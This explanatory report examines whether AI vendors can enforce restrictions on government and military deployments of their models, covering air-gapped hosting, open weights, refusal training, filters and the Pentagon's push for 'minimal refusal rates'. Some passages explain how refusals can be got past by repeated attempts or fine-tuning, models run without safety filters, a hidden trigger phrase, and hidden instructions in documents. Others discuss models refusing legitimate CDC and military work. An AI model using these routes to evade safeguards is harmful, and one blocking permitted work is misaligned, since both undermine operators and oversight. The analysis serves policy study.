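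Albergotti reported that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved of the use of its technology, and told the Pentagon. A senior administration official gave Axios a more pointed version, in which an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said that the way Anthropic raised the question implied possible disapproval, because "people were shot". Both versions depend heavily on how one person at Palantir interpreted Anthropic's tone.

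Anthropic called the account false. A spokesperson said that the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That statement does not rule out that someone mentioned the raid in a technical conversation. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. The government does not dispute this.

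Michael has explained why the report alarmed the department. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes the podcast, on which he recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such raid and left troops at risk. He took this worry to Hegseth, and said the department's leaders then realised how much they depended on a single supplier with no alternative. They cared about Anthropic's supposed disapproval because they feared it might lead to an interruption.

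By March the conversation was part of the formal case. In the memorandum supporting the supply chain risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the existing terms clearly allowed that use. A later declaration traced this to a comment that one unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, about morality or law, or about something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The court did not see how one question could reasonably justify a fear of sabotage.

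If the officials' account is right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir because it had no logs of its own. Palantir was a poor source because the Pentagon is an important customer and Palantir, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. Palantir had good reason to pass the question on to the Pentagon and little reason to help Anthropic investigate. If Anthropic's account is right, it did not try to find out from Palantir.

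Contractors sometimes tell a vendor about a planned use to get permission. Albergotti reported that in 2025 Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The restriction had some effect in those cases because the contractors asked first. A contractor that believed its use was already allowed, or that did not want to risk a refusal, could have gone ahead without Anthropic knowing.

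The dispute over the raid may make vendors more reluctant to ask questions. The California court held that asking probing questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary. But Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court, and the designation survived in the separate appeal. Another vendor that hears a rumour about its model might reasonably keep quiet, particularly if it can neither confirm the rumour nor stop the use.

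### GenAI.mil

Most Defense Department staff use these models through GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. The department announced it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Talks about adding Claude had begun that autumn, and they started the contract dispute that ended Claude's use on classified networks. The department told Anthropic it would have to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop all except its bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

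Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, joined the portal in August after months of security testing. Staff can use it with controlled unclassified information, according to Oliverio (2026) in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. It offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and customised versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms. The department expects people to use it mainly for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Starshield AI supplies the portal's version of Grok.

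The portal has grown quickly. By early July, the department had recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is roughly two-thirds of the people the department built it for. A person who asked one question counts the same as one who used it all day, so the figures are better evidence of reach than of how much work the models do.

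All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, but that clearance doesn't determine who operates the servers or who can read the prompts. ChatGPT Mil could meet the standard on OpenAI's servers or on a cloud company's. Vincent noted in September that suppliers and deployment methods differ between the department's classified and unclassified systems. The court's findings about Claude Gov therefore may not apply to the portal.

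At a defence technology conference in September, an official who asked not to be named complained to Vincent that "There's no API access to GenAI.mil." The official could not connect the models to an email inbox or build agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. The complaint about agents probably concerns ones that connect to other software, since the department was already training sailors to build AI agents in July. The official also said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Another official was happier, and had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

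The missing API also limits misuse. Without one, a person has to paste text into a chat window or upload files, which would be slow for a million phone transcripts. An API would let a program send them automatically. The present limit works even if none of the three vendors can detect misuse. But the department controls that limit, and the official who complained said there was "a vision" to provide these features.

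## Models on the government's own machines

An agency that runs a model on machines it controls can keep every prompt on its own network. No cloud company handles the traffic, and the vendor has no server in the path where it could block a request. But the agency has to house and maintain the hardware and obtain the model's weights. It can buy a sealed system with the vendor's model installed, negotiate for a private copy of a model the vendor does not publish, or download an open-weight model.

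### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that customers install in their own buildings. Google built the air-gapped edition to stay permanently disconnected from the internet, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud argued that before then, organisations that had to keep their data on site could use only open-source models, and usually had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. The air-gapped edition is authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions.

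Google first surveys the building for space, power and cooling, and then a hardware company ships the racks. Because the software cannot arrive over a network, someone downloads it on a connected machine, copies it to an external drive or thumb drive and carries it in, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains. Staff then compare a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to make sure nothing changed on the way.

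The customer decides who administers the system. Google, a partner company or both can operate it, and the customer can choose the operators' citizenship and clearance, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. An agency can also operate it alone. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* recommends that infrastructure operators maintain the hardware, install updates and monitor security logs. Platform administrators, who manage users and their permissions, can also view logs.

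An air gap therefore does not always keep the vendor's employees away from the logs. If Google staff operate the infrastructure, they work inside the agency's closed system, although their colleagues at headquarters cannot reach it. The customer decides how long to keep logs and controls access to its data. The support guidelines in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air gapped* also require the customer to leave that data out of requests for technical help.

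Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require an agency that operates the system itself to install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. They also let Google stop maintaining a piece of software with a year's notice, or require an upgrade sooner to fix a serious security risk. Thirty days could be very short for an agency that tests every new model before use, as the Defense Department did with Claude Gov. But Google cannot push an update across an air gap or check from outside whether the agency has installed one.

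To protect Google's technology, the licence bars an agency from extracting the model, reverse-engineering it, or using its answers to build a similar one. The agency must limit access to the model files to a small number of people with a legitimate need, keep access logs, and lock the rooms that hold the machines. When the order ends, it must stop using the model and delete every copy. Google owns any version the agency fine-tunes (trains further on its own data), but only the agency may use it.

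Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also applies, and Google can change it during the contract. Some restrictions might surprise a government buyer. For example, a military hospital could use Gemini to schedule appointments but not for clinical purposes. Government customers get the same rights as commercial ones unless they negotiate different terms.

Google may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects that the customer is extracting the model or using it to build a competing product. On its own servers, Google could do this in seconds. On an air-gapped system that the agency operates, Google would first need a reason to suspect the agency, and would then have to ask it to stop.

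Google makes a portable version for use in places such as tents and repurposed buildings. It weighs about 100 pounds, and two people can carry it. Google Cloud installs the software before handing the device over and wipes the device when it is returned. The customer handles updates and monitoring in between. The device can translate, transcribe speech and read text in images, but Gemini is not among its listed services. Its audit log stays on the device until someone connects the device to a data centre and copies the log over.

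Google's connected edition also runs Gemini on a server in the customer's building, but the server must stay in constant contact with Google. An agency that wants independence from the vendor should therefore check what the software needs to keep running, as well as who owns the machine.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico built the first atomic bombs and still works on the US nuclear arsenal. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the lab for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, on the lab's Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) names Microsoft as a partner in the deployment.

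In May, OpenAI representatives brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI sold o3 to the public only as a service on remote servers. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons labs, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use the model from their desktop computers much as anyone else uses a chatbot.

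Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory first used the Venado supercomputer for many kinds of research. By late August the lab had moved it to a classified network, where it was to be used for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists also use Venado to simulate how a nuclear weapon would behave under stress, because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the lab, told Vox that demand was overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

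OpenAI kept some influence over how the labs use the model. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. Those researchers can discuss classified projects that the rest of the company may not know about. OpenAI's influence is greater than what Anthropic had with Claude Gov, where Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores.

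A review of use cases is still much weaker than monitoring. The reviewers judge the project as the lab describes it, but a scientist may later ask the model about something else. OpenAI's announcement mentions no right to read logs, block an answer or withdraw the model. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so its logs stay on the lab's own network. OpenAI's cleared researchers could presumably see them only if the lab agreed.

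In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor the lab gave the licence terms or explained how the lab would get newer models. Because there is no outside connection, someone would probably have to carry those in as well. On 28 August, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the lab announced that Venado was running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

The briefcases and guards were there to protect OpenAI's property as well as the lab. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes unreleased model weights as high-value targets for foreign spies, because a rival that steals them can speed up its own development. Each copy a vendor hands over is another that could be stolen. This may be one reason vendors of closed models seldom hand over their weights, even to customers they trust.

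Moving Venado to the classified network also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using the machine. Partly for this reason, the lab is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which will separate the weapons research from the less sensitive science. Vox reported in April 2026 that the lab expected them that summer. In July, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) still described them as machines that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build.

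### Open-weight models

An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers without the vendor's agreement, and the vendor may never learn that the agency is using it. The agency's own staff or contractors administer the system and decide who can read the logs. If the vendor later publishes a better model, the agency can keep using the old one for as long as it likes.

Chinese local governments adopted open-weight models quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. By 10 February, the Longgang district of Shenzhen had put R1 on its government network and opened it to every department, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). Within a week, Shenzhen was offering services built on R1 to agencies across the city through its government cloud, as EyeShenzhen's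 *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) reported.

Nearby Guangzhou announced on 16 February that it had installed R1 and another DeepSeek model, V3. The city's data bureau ran them on the government extranet, a private network open to selected outside users. Engineers had adapted the models to Chinese-made hardware, according to Pandaily's *Chinese City Shenzhen Introduced “AI Civil Servants”*. The city planned to use them to explain policies to residents and to send complaints from its 12345 hotline to the right department.

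Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by March. The count shows how easy the models are to install, but not how much work they do. Most of the evidence comes from state media and from the governments themselves, which had good reason to announce that they were using a celebrated Chinese model. Thome found that they still used it mostly for customer and business services.

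Futian, also in Shenzhen, introduced "digital employees" based on DeepSeek in 2025. In March 2026 the district launched a new version that adapts OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and can plan and carry out multistep tasks, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). The district could combine DeepSeek and OpenClaw without asking either developer.

Licences for open-weight models differ considerably in what they forbid:

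- **gpt-oss.** OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the product for any purpose. A short usage policy asks users to obey the law.
- **Llama.** Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, with an acceptable use policy that bans military, espionage and nuclear uses, among others. In November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.
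- **DeepSeek.** R1 has the MIT licence, which places no limits on use. The first version of V3 came with a licence that banned military use, so Guangzhou was running two models from the same company under quite different rules.

An agency that downloads gpt-oss gets something close to the "all lawful purposes" term that the Defense Department demanded from Anthropic, without having to negotiate. However, the model is less capable than the ones OpenAI sells.

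Meta's ban shows that a licence gives a vendor little control once a model's weights are published. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta objected that the use was unauthorised, but the researchers had the weights, so Meta could not cut off their access by closing an account. Meta knew about the project only because the researchers had published a paper.

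### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. The weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters, and the memory they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI work, has 141 GB of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, so the trillion-parameter model fits with 128 GB to spare. The server needs that space for everything else, including the intermediate results it keeps for each open conversation to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. These results take up more memory as documents get longer and more people use the model. If the results for each analyst's long report took up 4 GB, for example, the server could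 hold at most 32 sets of them at once.

Vendors often store parameters at two bytes each during training and round them later to save space. Rounding to one byte halves the memory and usually reduces accuracy slightly. The table applies the same arithmetic to some real models and the trillion-parameter example.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Left on a 1,128 GB server |
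|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About half | About 65 GB | About 1,063 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| Example | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 128 GB |
| Example, unrounded | 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | Needs a second server |

DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may require a different 37 billion. Guangzhou therefore needed enough chips to hold all 671 GB of the model, even for a hotline that received one call at a time.

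The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs only about 16 GB, which a good laptop has. An agency can run models of this size in a vehicle or a remote office. An office with one suitable workstation could summarise documents without a data centre, a cloud contract or a network connection.

Google's connected edition gives a good idea of the hardware a commercial model needs. Google Cloud requires one particular Dell server with eight H200 chips, two terabytes of ordinary memory and six 2,800-watt power supplies. That server runs Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Google does not publish Flash's size, but its weights presumably take up less than 1,128 GB, the combined memory of the eight chips.

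A single server is enough for an office, but not for a whole defence ministry. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an AI accelerator, 320 times as many accelerators as the Dell server, though the lab also uses them for simulations. A supercomputer at Los Alamos can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Grider's team used to replace one after five or six years, and now replaces one after three to five. A small agency could spend far less, but its hardware would still be expensive and age quickly.

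### Which restrictions survive

A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are moved to the agency's machines, but anyone who holds the weights in usable form can retrain it to refuse less. Google's terms allow customers to fine-tune its models with the tools it provides, but forbid reverse-engineering them. An agency can fine-tune an open-weight model with any tools it likes.

An agency that hosts a model decides whether to run separate filters alongside it. Meta, for example, publishes a classifier called Llama Guard that checks prompts and answers, but an agency can install Llama without it. Even when an agency runs a filter, the warnings go to its administrators, not to the vendor.

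The written terms still bind a customer that has signed them, but the vendor has difficulty finding out about a breach. Microsoft, for example, said it could not see how Israel's military used its software on the military's own servers. OpenAI's cleared researchers have a better chance than most of detecting a breach, since they can at least talk to the people at the labs. Google's staff might notice misuse if they operate an air-gapped system, although the agency controls their access to its data.

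A vendor of closed models can also refuse to supply its next model. This matters more as the installed model ages, and Los Alamos would presumably want OpenAI's newer models for its weapons research. But a refusal takes time to have an effect, because an agency that likes its current model can keep using it, even if the contract requires it to stop. The vendor would then have to go to court, unless it had built in a technical lock such as encrypted weights.

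For open-weight models, withholding a new version is an even weaker threat. If Meta stopped publishing Llama, an agency could keep using its old copy or switch to another company's model. Most of the work of switching would be testing.

### Why governments choose it

France has made self-hosting part of a national programme. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry awarded a three-year framework agreement to Mistral AI, a French vendor that publishes the weights of some of its models. The agreement covers the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026).

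The French forces get models, assistants and tools for searching documents. The ministry wanted the option to run them on its own premises or in a private cloud to keep strict control of its data, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Washington has much less power over a French company's model on a French military server, so choosing a French vendor also protects the ministry against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, when foreign users lost Anthropic's most advanced models.

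Singapore chose to bring in an American model instead. Three of its public bodies were among the first users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud: GovTech, which builds the government's digital services; the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other security services; and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, part of the defence ministry. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists them alongside KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company. This arrangement lets a country without a leading AI company use a strong commercial model while keeping its data at home, but the country still depends on Google for new releases and on the United States for permission to export them.

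Guangzhou went furthest towards independence. It ran a Chinese model on Chinese hardware, so neither an American vendor nor an American chip maker could interrupt the service. European governments would find this harder, because even a ministry that uses Mistral's models will probably run them on American chips.

Some European governments may prefer a compromise. In November 2026, Google announced that Gemini would come to Cloud Dedicated, one of its "sovereign" clouds for European customers who want more local control (Fraga, 2026, *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*). An agency using it would not have to run the machines itself but would have to trust the operator.

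### What they give up

Self-hosting makes an agency responsible for problems that a cloud company would otherwise handle. It needs engineers to keep the servers running, replace failed chips and fix security holes, and on classified systems they all need clearances. If use doubles during a crisis, the agency cannot rent more capacity for a week. Its staff have to wait unless it bought enough capacity in advance, much of which sits idle the rest of the time.

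An agency on a closed network also loses the benefit of what the vendor learns from other customers. A vendor that sees a new attack on one customer can adjust its filters for all of them, often within days, but the agency gets that protection only when someone carries in an update. Because the vendor can't see the agency's prompts, it also can't notice that an intruder is using the agency's model or that an employee is copying out large amounts of data.

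The models on closed networks also tend to be older or smaller. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* listed Gemini Flash-8B among the services covered by the product's Secret-level authorisation. Google released Flash-8B in 2024. As its name suggests, it has about eight billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the larger gpt-oss model. It can sort and summarise documents cheaply, but it is a poor choice for difficult analysis if a current model is available.

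In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months. This gap matters little for translating letters or sorting complaints, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software, where an opponent may already have the newer model. The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so a Western defence ministry that will not run a Chinese model on its classified network has to choose from weaker models and faces a wider gap.

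## Refusals trained into the model

If a vendor wants a restriction to hold on a machine it cannot reach, it has to build the restriction into the model before delivery. Refusal training does this by changing the model's weights. If a model running on the vendor's servers declines to explain how to culture anthrax, it will also decline on an air-gapped machine, unless someone who holds the weights retrains it.

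### How training produces a refusal

A language model first learns to continue whatever text it receives by training on a huge collection of text. At that stage it may answer a question about nerve agents as readily as a harmless one. The vendor then trains it on example conversations in which dangerous requests are refused. In a later stage, the model writes several replies to each request, people or another model grade them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better-graded replies more probable. After enough examples, the model also refuses requests that are similar but not identical to those in its training.

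Nobody can inspect a model's weights and find a list of what it will decline. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California lawsuit, a model samples its responses from a probability distribution instead of selecting them by predefined rules, so the same prompt can get two different answers. If a model declines a particular request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it declines 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A user who tries 20 times therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, and only whoever operates the servers can notice the repeated attempts.

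A usage policy can forbid a purpose, such as mass surveillance of Americans, but it depends on the customer to keep a promise. A trained refusal doesn't, but the model has only the text it receives, which usually doesn't show who is asking or why. Training therefore works better against obviously dangerous requests than against a project made up of thousands of ordinary-looking ones.

Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Defense Department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Such a call could waive a contractual ban within minutes, but changing what a deployed model declines takes a new model.

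Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic restricted mass surveillance and autonomous weapons both in its contracts and through safeguards built into Claude. In the Anthropic dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy on defence work. Both can be true if training makes Claude refuse some blatant requests but does not reliably prevent these uses. Anthropic also told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal use without human oversight, but a model that has not been trained for a task may still attempt it and do it badly.

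### The blocked prompts at the CDC

*A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), a press report reposted on a blog, gives the most specific account of why commercial Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its sources said Anthropic had effectively banned the word "pathogen" from prompts on the unclassified systems that many agencies used, to stop anyone from using Claude to create a bioweapon. CDC employees needed weeks to get permission to bypass the ban.

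If that account is right, the cause was probably a filter in front of the model. A model trained to refuse responds to the meaning of a whole request, so refusal training would be an odd way to block a single word. The fix also suggests a filter, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not mention a new model when it describes how Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

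The press report dates the ban to early 2026, while the court dates the incident to 2025. During the contract negotiations that winter, Anthropic told the Defense Department that the CDC issue was "now almost resolved", so it may have started in 2025 and ended in 2026. The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident in the lawsuit, but the court saw no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently.

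A filter's operator can exempt a single customer, though it may take weeks. If the refusals had instead been trained into the weights of a model on a closed network, CDC staff would have had to wait for a replacement model.

### Models tuned for government

Anthropic has built models for intelligence and defence agencies that, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A commercial model has some reason to decline work on a document stamped Secret, since a member of the public who has one probably has a leaked copy, but intelligence analysts handle such documents routinely. Anthropic also said it had improved the models' grasp of intelligence and defence documents, languages that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data.

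In its court complaint, Anthropic describes Claude Gov as less likely to refuse requests about military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no refusal rates in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI changed for the military. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from the models themselves, while OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that everyone else used, which kept its standard guardrails and could still refuse some prompts. A few days later, Axios reported that all three companies had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails. The two reports may describe different things, because OpenAI had accepted the "all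 lawful uses" term, which removes restrictions from the contract but does not remove refusals trained into the model.

ChatGPT Mil, which reached GenAI.mil in August, is a custom version, but the customisation that officials have described concerns security. A defence official told Tucker that engineers had built it to be separate from the commercial model so that it could handle controlled information. A former official said that before such products are approved, DISA builds the environment and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might break in or the model might get out. Neither step measures how often the model refuses legitimate work.

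ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, and a source told Vincent that GPT-5.6 Terra would soon follow. A new model can refuse different requests than the old one did, even if the product's name and contract stay the same. Even less is public about Grok for Government. The department's launch announcement promoted Grok's reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks", and xAI did not respond to Vincent's questions.

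Refusals may rarely matter for most work on the portal. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat, and a request to fill in a travel form is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The best evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI comes from contract documents that The Intercept, a news outlet, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published in September 2026, reports on them. One document, version "P00003" of OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the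 models should stop refusing.

OpenAI says that it rejected this wording when the department proposed it in a draft, and that the signed contract does not include it. The department says the phrase is not in any "active" contract with the company, which leaves open whether an earlier version contained it.

There are reasons to doubt that the document was only a draft. The Intercept had asked for final contracts and told the Pentagon to exclude drafts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. In a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed to The Intercept that its copy was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the copy was not the final version and promised the correct one, without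 giving a date.

None of this proves that OpenAI signed the clause, since a government office can release the wrong file. The Intercept is also in a dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for using its articles in training. But OpenAI's own explanation confirms that the department asked for fewer refusals.

Three weeks after the February signing, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that the company is "not providing the DoW with 'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models". That contract has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

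The promise and the requested wording do not strictly contradict each other. A vendor could train a model to refuse almost nothing a military planner would ask but still refuse to help design a nerve agent. That model would have had safety training and would have a minimal refusal rate on the planner's work. A refusal rate means little without a specified set of prompts. The wording fits less well with OpenAI's criticism, in the same statement, of other AI companies that had "reduced or removed" guardrails for national security customers. OpenAI has since told The Intercept, for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

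### Should a military model refuse at all?

The Pentagon most fears a refusal that nobody knew about beforehand. In May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the federal appeals court in Washington that Claude could contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). She also argued that a model failure during active operations could endanger service members' lives, Newsday reported.

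Even a vendor that hides nothing cannot give a complete list of what its model will refuse, because the model learns refusals from examples. The harm from a refusal depends on the task. If the model declines to summarise a report, an analyst can rephrase the request or read the report. Missile defence may leave no time for that. Michael has said that the dispute with Anthropic followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

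The argument also applies to other vendors, though. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If OpenAI supplies only models with safety training, as it says, its models could also unexpectedly refuse a request.

Michael has raised a different worry, that Anthropic's values could make Claude's work worse without any refusal. He told CNBC that Claude has a "different policy preference" built in, pointing to the constitution, Anthropic's document on ethics and safety for the model. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports him saying that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons or body armour as a result. Such a flaw would be more dangerous than a refusal, because the user would not notice it. But the California court found very little in the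 government's record to explain the government's fear of hidden biases in Claude.

Vendors argue that safeguards make a model safer for the military too. OpenAI says it will not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Fortune quotes Amodei saying that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Unreliability is a good reason to forbid that use, but a weaker reason to train refusals into the model, since a refusal does not make the model better at telling soldiers from civilians. The department could also reply that its commanders already decide when a weapon is reliable enough.

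The case for refusals is stronger where the agency and the vendor want to prevent the same thing. An employee might ask for help making a pathogen, or an intruder might use a stolen login. An AI agent might read a document with a hidden instruction to delete files. A model trained to decline almost nothing would be more likely to comply in each case.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. But she also objected to private companies deciding which guardrails should constrain a state's use of force.

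### What testing can find

An agency can find some of these refusals by testing the model before using it. Refusals are easy to recognise, so if a model regularly declines to discuss bomb damage, a few dozen prompts will show it. Testers should run each prompt many times, because answers vary, and test the finished application, because its standing instructions can change what the model declines. The results remain useful until someone replaces the model or alters the application.

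Rare refusals are much harder to find. If a model declines one legitimate request in every 1,000, the chance that it answers 3,000 test prompts without a refusal is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no refusals in 3,000 prompts can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but not that it is zero. At one refusal per 1,000 prompts, GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users would meet about 2,000 refusals a week even if each asked only one question.

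The calculation also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones. Testers write their prompts in calm conditions, while an operation may produce long conversations, garbled reports and unexpected requests. If someone had trained a model to fail on a particular phrase, ordinary tests would miss it unless they included that phrase. Finding the poor advice that Michael fears would require an expert who already knew what a good answer looked like.

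Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude Gov, so it has to tune the model's refusals using guesses about classified work and whatever feedback the department chooses to give.

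## Filters and human review while the model runs

In addition to training a model to refuse requests, a vendor can run classifiers alongside it and have people review what they flag. Together with the logs, these checks make up most of what vendors call a safety stack. They work only if the vendor has access to the traffic. Anthropic did not have that access on the Defense Department's classified networks, but OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had negotiated it.

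### How a filter works on a classified network

The operator of a classifier sets a threshold score for each prohibited category. When a prompt or answer scores above the threshold, the system can block the exchange, save it for a person to read, or do both. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more legitimate work.

An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it. It can also check earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents and the application's standing instructions, if the application passes them on. An output filter checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. The answer is often better evidence than the prompt, because many people have innocent reasons to ask about fertiliser but few need instructions for a bomb. Neither filter can detect where a document came from or what the user does with the answer.

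Prompts cannot leave a classified network, so the filter has to run inside it and the log has to stay there. A log of Secret prompts is itself Secret, so any reviewer, including one from OpenAI, needs a clearance, a need to know and a terminal on that network. OpenAI's new monitoring system for commercial customers sends the company only the category and severity of a suspected problem. A similar system might work on a classified network, but an official would probably have to approve even that information before it left.

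Filters are also harder to update, because someone has to bring each new version into the network and the officials responsible for the system have to accept it. The department tested each Claude Gov model before using it, and a fix could take weeks to arrive if the department tests filters the same way. If it instead lets OpenAI install updates freely, OpenAI can change what the military's system will answer from one day to the next.

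### What OpenAI said it had agreed

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February and described it publicly the next day. It promised to deploy its models only in the cloud, with a safety stack that it runs itself, and not on edge devices, the computers inside field equipment such as drones. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI said it could therefore "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

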